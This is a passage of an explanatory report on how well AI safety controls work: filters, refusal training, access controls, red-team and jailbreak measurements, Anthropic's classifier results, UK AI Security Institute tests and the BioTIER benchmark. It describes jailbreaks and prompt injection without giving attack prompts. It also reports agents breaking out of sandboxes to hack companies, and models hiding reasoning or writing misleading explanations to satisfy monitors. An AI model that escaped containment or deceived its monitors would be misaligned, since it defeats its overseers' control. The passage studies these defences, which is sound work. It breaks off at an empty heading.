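# Evidence that AI safety controls work, and whether regulators should require particular explanation tools

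## Safety controls, explanation tools and release reviews

A safety control, or safeguard, is a measure that reduces the chance that people misuse an AI system or that the system misbehaves, or that limits the harm when either happens. Developers put such controls on general-purpose AI (chatbots, coding assistants and other systems that can do many kinds of task) because much of the knowledge in these systems has both helpful and harmful uses. For example, information that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants a weapon. Some controls change the model during training. Others operate outside it, such as programs that screen text, rules about who may open an account, and staff who investigate suspicious use.

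The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of these controls. It summarises the research for governments, with guidance from over 100 experts, and makes no policy recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, has covered the same subject from the developers' perspective.

### One harmful request, from sign-up to ban

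Suppose a person wants a chatbot to help them produce a dangerous pathogen. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can intervene at several points.

The first control, account checks, applies before a person types anything. Account checks are a form of access control, which limits who may use a model, which version they get and on what conditions. A developer may block users from sanctioned countries, ask for proof of identity, or keep a less restricted version for vetted researchers. The aim is to keep some people out and make the rest traceable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) still marked identity checks as experimental or proposed. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed user vetting among the measures that companies take. Such checks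 slow down honest customers, raise privacy concerns and shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

When a user sends a request, an input filter scores the text before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". A developer can build one quickly by instructing an existing language model to act as judge, but this requires extra computing on every message. A dedicated classifier takes more work to train but needs less computing to run. Either way, someone has to choose the score at which the filter blocks a message. A stricter setting stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, such as questions from biology students.

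If a harmful request passes the filter, the model's refusal training should lead it to refuse. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward the kinds of answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system working from written principles. This training changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove its knowledge, and people who can modify the model can undo the training cheaply. Some developers therefore remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge.

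An output filter then checks the answer to catch dangerous content produced by a request that looked innocent. A fast filter can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

Developers log exchanges so that automated monitors and staff can later spot patterns that no single message shows, or find what the filters missed. Logging does not itself stop a harmful exchange as it happens. The Frontier Model Forum gives Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as an example of human review, in which authorised employees look at flagged content when the automated classifier is not confident enough. People judge ambiguous cases better than classifiers do, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

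The last step is to ban the account, which is meant to prevent further attempts. In severe cases, a developer may also go to the police. Bengio and colleagues point out that bans can also hinder researchers who probe a model to make it safer.

Refusal training and automated screening of inputs and outputs are the core of this sequence. In July 2025, the safety frameworks of all the Frontier Model Forum's member firms mentioned both techniques, while only some mentioned staged release, location blocks and long-term abuse monitoring. One objection to refusing openly is that a malicious user learns to try something else, and the next attempt may be harder to detect. Some developers might therefore prefer to monitor the user without refusing, but that works only if they catch the user before the help already given matters.

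Developers combine these layers because each one misses some harmful requests. If an input filter misses one harmful request in ten, and an output filter independently misses one in ten of those that get through, one in a hundred gets past both. That result depends on the filters failing independently. If every harmful request that gets past the input filter also gets past the output filter, the combined miss rate is still one in ten and the second filter adds no protection.

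Most of the sequence of safety controls is unavailable for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer has no accounts to check or ban, sees no logs and cannot recall downloaded copies. Users can also strip out the safeguards that remain.

### Controls on agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by using tools to run code, edit files, send messages or hand work to other agents. Its actions may cause harm, so filtering text is not enough.

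Developers respond by limiting what the agent can access and do. They can run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no access to the internet and outside systems. Permissions determine which files or databases the agent may open, and some actions require a person's approval. Developers can also set time limits on autonomous work and monitor the agent's inputs, outputs or actions to detect and stop harmful behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum treats these limits as a backstop for containing damage when other safeguards fail.

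These controls all get in the way of an agent's work. An agent in a tight sandbox cannot do jobs that require the open internet, and a person who must approve hundreds of actions tends either to slow the work down or to trust the machine too much. Sandboxes also fail. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In October around 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news item based on Reuters. They wanted the most advanced models to start out air-gapped, with no connection to external networks.

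### Red teams, jailbreaks and capability thresholds

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that looks for jailbreaks and other weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing and look for the worst case. Any weakness it finds is real, but a failure to find one is much less informative, because the result depends on who was on the team, how many rounds they had, and what access and tools they were given. Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

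How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to take further precautions. The promise is usually an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a level, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. A developer may therefore act because it cannot show that a model is below the threshold, which is sensible when the tests are rough. Thresholds are mostly described in words, and developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

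### How much evidence there is, and who holds it

In section 3.3 of their survey, Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards help but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. They identify the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI systems as a key challenge for policymakers.

Most of the available figures on safety controls concern attacks. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers also report results for prompt injection, in which instructions planted in outside material steer an AI system. In their figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over the period but remained relatively high. Such figures show that determined people can get past safeguards in a test. They are of little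 use for estimating how often a safeguard stops a real person with bad intentions, or how much harm it prevents. Those estimates require incident reports and records of actual use, most of which developers hold.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers "vary widely in how much information they share about their safeguards and monitoring". Most now publish a system card with a new model, which gives the results of pre-release tests and basic facts about training and limitations. Some add a fuller account of how they manage risk. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company follows its own safety framework, because little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

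The evidence also differs by technique. Developers have put nearly all the most advanced models through adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They had made little use of methods for interpreting a model's internals, or of mathematical proofs of its safety, in production systems when the survey appeared in February 2026. The date matters especially for agents, because the break-ins that Hiscott and colleagues described came to light afterwards.

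### Four kinds of explanation tool

An explanation tool is any technique meant to show why a model produced an output or what it is computing. Four families of these tools come up often in the debate.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one output. If a model gives a loan application a low score, for example, the method might attribute most of that score to the applicant's income and a little to the length of their credit history.

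Activation probes are small classifiers that use the intermediate numbers a model computes to detect a property such as harmful content or deception. They use little compute and are fast enough to run while the model answers, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

A third family of methods, called mechanistic interpretability, looks for the parts of a model that carry out particular steps of its computation and for how each step affects the next. These methods require large simplifying assumptions because a model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads what it represents across many of them.

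Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Anyone can read it, but it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what caused the output.

Whether models explain their reasoning faithfully is a current concern. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning, or of writing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The sources are unnamed and the models unreleased, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is consistent with a published finding, cited by Bengio and colleagues, that training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead.

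Some explanation tools also serve as safety controls. A probe that flags dangerous requests is a monitor, and a developer can count how many it catches and misses without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

### Release reviews and the two questions

A release review is an assessment of whether and how to release a model. In the version the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds controls, tests them, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

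Models are mostly reviewed by the companies that built them, some of which have an internal panel to do it. Companies may also bring in specialist red-teaming firms, give selected academics privileged access, or pay outsiders who report flaws, but the company usually makes the final decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Governments have started to do their own evaluations, though not always publicly. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models and was not publishing it.

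Anyone who carries out a release review, or writes the rules for one, must decide whether the safety controls work and whether to require a particular explanation tool before the model is released. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. People often treat them as one question because it seems reasonable to assume that nobody can vouch for a system they do not understand.

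Testers can measure how well a content filter works without knowing how the model produces its answers. In their survey, Bengio and colleagues call filtering a "very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", though they note that it needs extra computing and that some attacks get through. They also find that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A filter can still block an answer about pathogens, and a tester can find out how often it does so by sending requests and counting the blocked answers.

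A model can also be fully explained and still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a formula with five inputs to decide which patients to send home. The hospital has printed every weight, and a clerk could work out any patient's score by hand. However, one weight has the wrong sign, so a condition that makes patients more fragile lowers their risk score, and the hospital sends the wrong patients home. The explanation gives an inspector a good chance of spotting the mistake, which is the best argument for asking for one. But patients are no safer until somebody corrects the sign, and the formula would have passed a rule that required only an explanation.

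## What it means for a control to work

A safety control works to the extent that it lowers risk compared with the same system without it, so testers have to examine both versions to measure its effectiveness. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives usable answers to 3 out of 100 dangerous requests. If it gives 60 with its safeguards switched off, the safeguards prevent 95% of those answers. If it gives only 4, the safeguards prevent a quarter of them, and most of the protection comes from the model's limited knowledge. In that case, a developer would be unwise to rely on the same safeguards for a more capable model.

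Some evaluators already compare models with and without safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each answer against a list of criteria and counted it as harmful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. The halfway mark is a judgement, and an answer just below it counts as a failed attack even though it might still help someone.

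### Four claims and the evidence for each

A developer who says a control works may mean that it is in place, that it performs well on ordinary traffic, that it withstands attempts to defeat it, or that it reduces harm in the world. The US standards agency, NIST, separates similar claims in computer security. Under its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

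Someone has to inspect the running system, including its settings and logs, to confirm that a control is in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors do this, with deep, secure access to non-public information. One inspection per model may not be enough, since a company can offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model.

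To learn how a new filter affects ordinary traffic, a developer has to test it on real exchanges. The filter can run in the background and record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this before reporting how often their filter flagged real users. Such a trial gives a good idea of how much the filter will inconvenience users, but not of how many harmful requests it will miss, because ordinary traffic contains so few of them.

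Red teams test whether a control withstands an adversary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, such as higher limits on the number of requests or even the model's parameters. This makes the estimate of the control's strength cautious. Pay also matters, because a tester with little to gain may stop long before a determined attacker would.

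The claim about harm in the world is the hardest to support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-team exercises end when harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could have used it. Reports on these exercises also rarely establish what the same person could have done with a search engine. The paper proposes measuring uplift, the amount by which an AI system raises a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other tools allow. One group of participants works with ordinary tools, and another has the AI system as well. The system also attempts the task alone, to show whether people add anything to its output. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

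To judge a safeguard this way, a study would need to compare people using the protected model with people using the unprotected one. Suppose novices complete 10% of a task with ordinary tools, 30% with the unprotected model and 12% with the protected one (invented figures again). The uplift ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, which is good evidence for the safeguard on that task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task must be a harmless substitute, and success at it may not predict success at making a weapon.

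A small study can also make a model look safe by failing to detect an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance how large an uplift would matter, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the results show that the uplift is smaller than that, rather than just finding no significant difference.

Even a strong safeguard may prevent little harm if the person it stops can go elsewhere. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between companies and warned that malicious users could shop around for a model that will help them. A study of one model cannot measure how much harm its safeguards prevent, because that depends on what else is available.

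### What an attack success rate leaves out

The most common measure of a safeguard's strength is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that still get a usable answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates often cannot be compared.

The number of attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, someone who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack was allowed 392 attempts per request and the other was allowed one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but these figures do not show which attack was better.

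Testers also have to decide which answers count as successful attacks, and they usually leave this to another program. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge counts too many failed attacks as successes, while on the other it misses too many real ones. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, so two equally safe systems appear to differ by 14 percentage points.

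The requests in a safety test may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activity from an earlier test set. Answering any of them was supposed to break OpenAI's rules, but the researchers judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model's safety score gets worse when it gives useful answers to such prompts.

Attacks may still have some chance of success even if every attempt in testing fails. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing 1,000 failures would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% per attempt. When every attempt fails, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

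An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against a system with a 0.3% failure rate has a chance of 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower than 0.3%, but the test cannot establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. Access controls can lower the attacker's chance of success. If a developer bans the attacker after ten attempts, that chance is about 3% at the same failure rate, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

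*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem at the scale of a public service. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query *i* produces a harmful answer with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). That chance can approach certainty even when every *p*ᵢ is tiny.

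Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy by estimating the probability of a harmful answer for each query, so even a query that draws no harmful answer on a single attempt yields information. The highest probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, which lets the researchers extrapolate from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is much better than treating a clean test as proof of no risk. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt.

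### Hours and money

Another measure of a safeguard's strength is how much work it takes to defeat it. Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for most harmful requests in a domain. The definition varies between studies. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Cunningham and colleagues used eight target questions and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of them.

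How hard a control seems to break can depend on the unit used to measure effort. Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs in which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate, about 0.009 per thousand queries. But testers took an average of 33 hours to find a vulnerability in the second design, which was less than for the first. These figures rest on only two finds for one design and five for the other, so they are weak evidence of how the designs compare. Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the paid testing programme found no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the second design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

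Timm and colleagues tried random combinations of known techniques and estimated that finding one universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models where they found none, they could give only a minimum cost. Other reasonable ways of calculating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Both estimates are probably higher than what a skilled attacker would pay, because experts who chose the combinations themselves found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search did.

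All these figures measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak. Once somebody posts it online, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A safeguard that took 100 hours to break may therefore protect the public only as long as the person who broke it keeps the method private.

A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards with the second attack has a much less capable assistant, and a count of successful attacks doesn't measure this loss.

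### Wrong blocks and rare harm

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so measuring that rate is of little use without also measuring the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%, although the evidence that it resists attacks came from synthetic tests.

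Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the share of real traffic that their filter flagged to 0.05%. Suppose a service with that flag rate handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and the filter catches 9 of the 10. All of these numbers except the flag rate are invented. The filter would raise 5,000 flags, and only 9 of them, under 0.2%, would be correct.

How useful this filter is depends on what the developer does with a flag. It may be reasonable to block 4,991 harmless answers out of nearly 10 million in order to stop nine dangerous ones. If staff spend five minutes on each flag, they will need over 400 hours to find those nine. If the developer bans every flagged account, almost everyone it bans will be innocent.

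The share of correct flags also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If the same traffic contained 1,000 harmful exchanges and accuracy stayed the same, about 15% of flags would be correct. Developers rarely know how many exchanges are harmful, because they mostly learn about the ones they catch.

A filter can have a tiny false-positive rate overall and still wrongly block a large share of questions from a small group, such as virologists, because their questions are a small fraction of the total. A developer can reveal this by reporting the false-positive rate for biology questions separately.

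### Gaps in coverage and slow repairs

Coverage means the range of harmful requests a control handles. Averages hide gaps here too. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found on the older model no longer appeared. In the other four domains they tested, the newer model had about as many jailbreaks as the older one, or more. The biological result alone would have suggested that the safeguards had improved overall. Partly for this reason, the GovAI report recommends giving results by category of biological risk. It also notes that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

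No control catches everything, so the time it takes to detect and repair a failure matters too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's proposed checks on monitoring. They include whether monitors catch a high share of harmful actions, whether staff act on a warning before significant harm occurs, and whether monitors that review actions afterwards meet agreed time limits. These are sensible measures, but the framework listed them only as potential checks and did not state what evidence would be enough.

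Detection times are biased because a developer can calculate them only for failures it eventually detects. If a monitor detects nine incidents within an hour and misses the tenth entirely, the average detection time is still under an hour. Planting test incidents helps, since the developer knows how many there were. Repair times can also mislead, because an attack can be recorded as fixed after a patch that blocks its exact wording, even though a small variation still works.

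### Layers that fail together

Testing controls separately does not show how well they work together, because a control adds less protection when it fails on the same requests as the others. Three hypothetical controls that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between, and a small overlap in failures is enough to make the combined miss rate much higher than the calculation predicts. For example, three layers might each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the same 2% of requests always get past all three, and failures on the rest are independent, the three together miss just over 2%. That is about twenty times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent. To measure the overlap, testers have to send the same requests through every layer and count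 how many get past all of them.

Developers can reduce the overlap in what their controls miss by combining controls that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe seemed to pick up different warning signs from a separate classifier that reads the text. The two together could protect better than either alone, but some attacks may still get past both, especially if an attacker is looking for them.

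### Why a fixed test overstates protection

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks and counts how many succeed. It measures average performance over the list, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can reuse it. Suppose a filter recognises 98 of 100 known disguises for a harmful request. The static test gives an attack success rate of 2%. A person who tries the disguises in random order will need about 34 attempts on average to find one that works. If they then use it for every later request, the filter will stop almost none of those requests, even though it has not changed.

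Researchers met this problem in image recognition well before they met it in chatbots. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, testers have to attack the new version. Otherwise they measure only how well the developer fixed the faults that earlier tests had found.

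Defences can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on several defences against prompt injection. On one small open-weight model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that looked best in the fixed test let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. These are small models, so the figures may not carry over to leading systems. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had already reported a similar pattern, including a defence with a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark that offered essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. It concludes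 that passing fixed tests is not enough for a defence to be considered robust.

Static tests remain useful because they are inexpensive and repeatable, and different companies can run the same ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated assessments as broad and reproducible but poor at representing the back-and-forth of real misuse. A bad result is still informative, because a system that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to stop an expert. Timm and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the target out of their test, and they treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for security.

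### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has proposed a procedure for assessing safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. **State the requirements.** A developer turns a policy such as "users may not carry out cyber attacks" into a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from doing so. It should also name the kinds of attacker it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
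2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists its system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful help, its access safeguards, which keep attackers out, and its maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the plan.
3. **Document the evidence.** This may include red-team results for single controls and for the whole system, static tests and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
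4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was strong enough at release, so the developer has to keep testing it.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise it and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

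Stating requirements before testing is useful because it makes it harder for a developer to switch to a more modest claim after seeing the results. The procedure also makes the developer specify which attackers it means. Without that information, a success rate or a number of hours has no clear interpretation.

It does not set a pass mark, however. The developer writes the requirements and makes the final decision, so a safeguard can pass with thorough documentation against a weak requirement. According to the GovAI report, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across companies. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues try to connect tests to decisions by using the effort needed to evade a safeguard to model how much harm the AI system would add.

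## Tests of safeguards that block harmful requests

The UK AI Security Institute also attacks safeguards itself. Its red team works with developers to try to get forbidden answers from leading models, then reports what it found so they can fix the weaknesses. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

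Accuracy matters here because an attack can make a model much less useful, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of usefulness disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers cannot rely on it for safety.

### How long experts need

Since every system failed, the institute compares them by how long an expert took to break each one. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes because the system still had a publicly known weakness. Breaking a model released six months later took over 7 hours and a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

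The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, such as real-time monitoring, and to quicker repair of universal jailbreaks. But it compared only two models and does not name them. It also found that some recent models could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Some of the forty-fold difference may come from which companies built the two models rather than from six months of progress.

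The results for 2026 are similar. By May the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which appears to describe the same test, reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier safeguards.

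OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, seems to have gone through the same cycle. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

These are among the few results from testers who neither built nor sell the models. They are hard to check, though, because the institute keeps much of its research private. It also has no power to delay a release, and developers do not tell it how they trained their models.

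### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic has published much more detail about its own filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes rules about what the model may and may not discuss, generates artificial conversations from those rules, and trains classifiers on the conversations. The 2025 design used one classifier for requests and another for answers. After Anthropic found ways past this pair in later tests, Cunningham and colleagues built three successors.

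The first successor is a single classifier that reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so it can judge each part of the answer in light of the request. It needs about 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model has to read all the output.

The second successor reduces this cost by working in two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and forwards suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier never refuses anything, so Anthropic can set it to forward many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

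In the final design, an activation probe takes over the first stage with almost no extra computation. Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with the classifier's in nearly equal parts. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

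Anthropic invited outside red-teamers to attack all four designs and offered rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the programme. The table gives the results. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Red-team queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
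|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The single classifier's measured failure rate is about half that of the older pair, but it is based on only two failures in 226,000 queries. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, and the older pair's measured rate of 0.019 is well within that range.

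Testers found 15 serious failures in the two programmes together, and sent about a quarter of the queries to the single classifier. If the two designs were equally strong, about four of the failures should have occurred there, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 25% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement.

The evidence for the three newer designs as a group is stronger. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the two older designs, they would have such a small share of the failures less than 5% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats each query as an independent attempt, but a tester who is close to a working attack may send hundreds of similar queries.

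Anthropic also changed the conditions between programmes. For the last two designs, it replaced half the questions, paid more for attacks that worked on many questions, and gave testers sample questions and the marking criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably do not explain the lower failure rates.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious failure. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. The total hours may overstate how hard the system is to break, since the person who found the serious failure reported needing 30 hours. People who found nothing serious spent most of the remaining hours.

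Another limitation of all these tests is that the developer ran them. Every author worked at Anthropic, and the company set the questions, the pass mark and the rewards. To its credit, it published the failures and acknowledged that experts outside the programme had broken one of the newer designs. Government institutes in the UK and the US also tested versions of the system, as did the research organisation FAR.AI, but the paper does not give their results separately. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that its testers had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

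Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the classifier is perfect. A developer therefore has to test the complete system that customers use. The institute could not finish this test on GPT-5.5.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's earlier design when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of it. Compared with the 0.38% reported for the earlier design in Anthropic's 2025 paper, the fall is almost nine-tenths, but that figure comes from a different implementation and a different period.

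The final design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its main advantage over them is that it needs less computing, about an eighth as much as the two-classifier version. Anthropic also found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than a classifier did. The rate for all traffic can hide this effect on scientists.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* addresses this gap with a test made entirely of biology questions. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them over three rounds of review. They sorted the prompts into three groups:

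- **Catastrophe avoidance:** 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give to anyone.
- **Dual-use research:** 149 prompts concern knowledge that a model should withhold from the public but provide to researchers whose identity the developer has verified.
- **Related biology:** 144 prompts are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects, and a model should always answer them.

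SecureBio combines the first two groups into one score for refusing dangerous requests, and uses the third for a separate score for answering harmless ones. It tested 52 models from ten major developers, some dating back to 2022. Refusal rates for the dangerous requests ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. The models differed much less on harmless questions. Most answered nearly all of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%, refusing 36 of the 144.

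Models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse more harmless ones, mostly those closest to dangerous subjects. SecureBio concludes that developers could reduce this problem by defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests more clearly. A change to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supports this view. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added a check that refuses some requests at the interface other software uses to reach the model. Refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30%, and the model still answered as many harmless questions as before.

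The test probably understates how much refusals hinder scientists, because it counts refusal of the dual-use prompts as correct. These prompts make up over a third of the requests that a model is supposed to refuse, and SecureBio itself considers them suitable for verified researchers. A scientist with a legitimate reason to ask but no verified account would therefore count as correctly blocked. How much this hinders scientists depends on how easily they can get verified access, which BioTIER does not measure.

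So far BioTIER measures only how models respond to direct requests in English. SecureBio plans to test jailbreaks and judge the quality of answers later. A skilled attacker could therefore still quickly jailbreak a model that refuses every dangerous prompt in BioTIER.

### The same attacks on four developers' models

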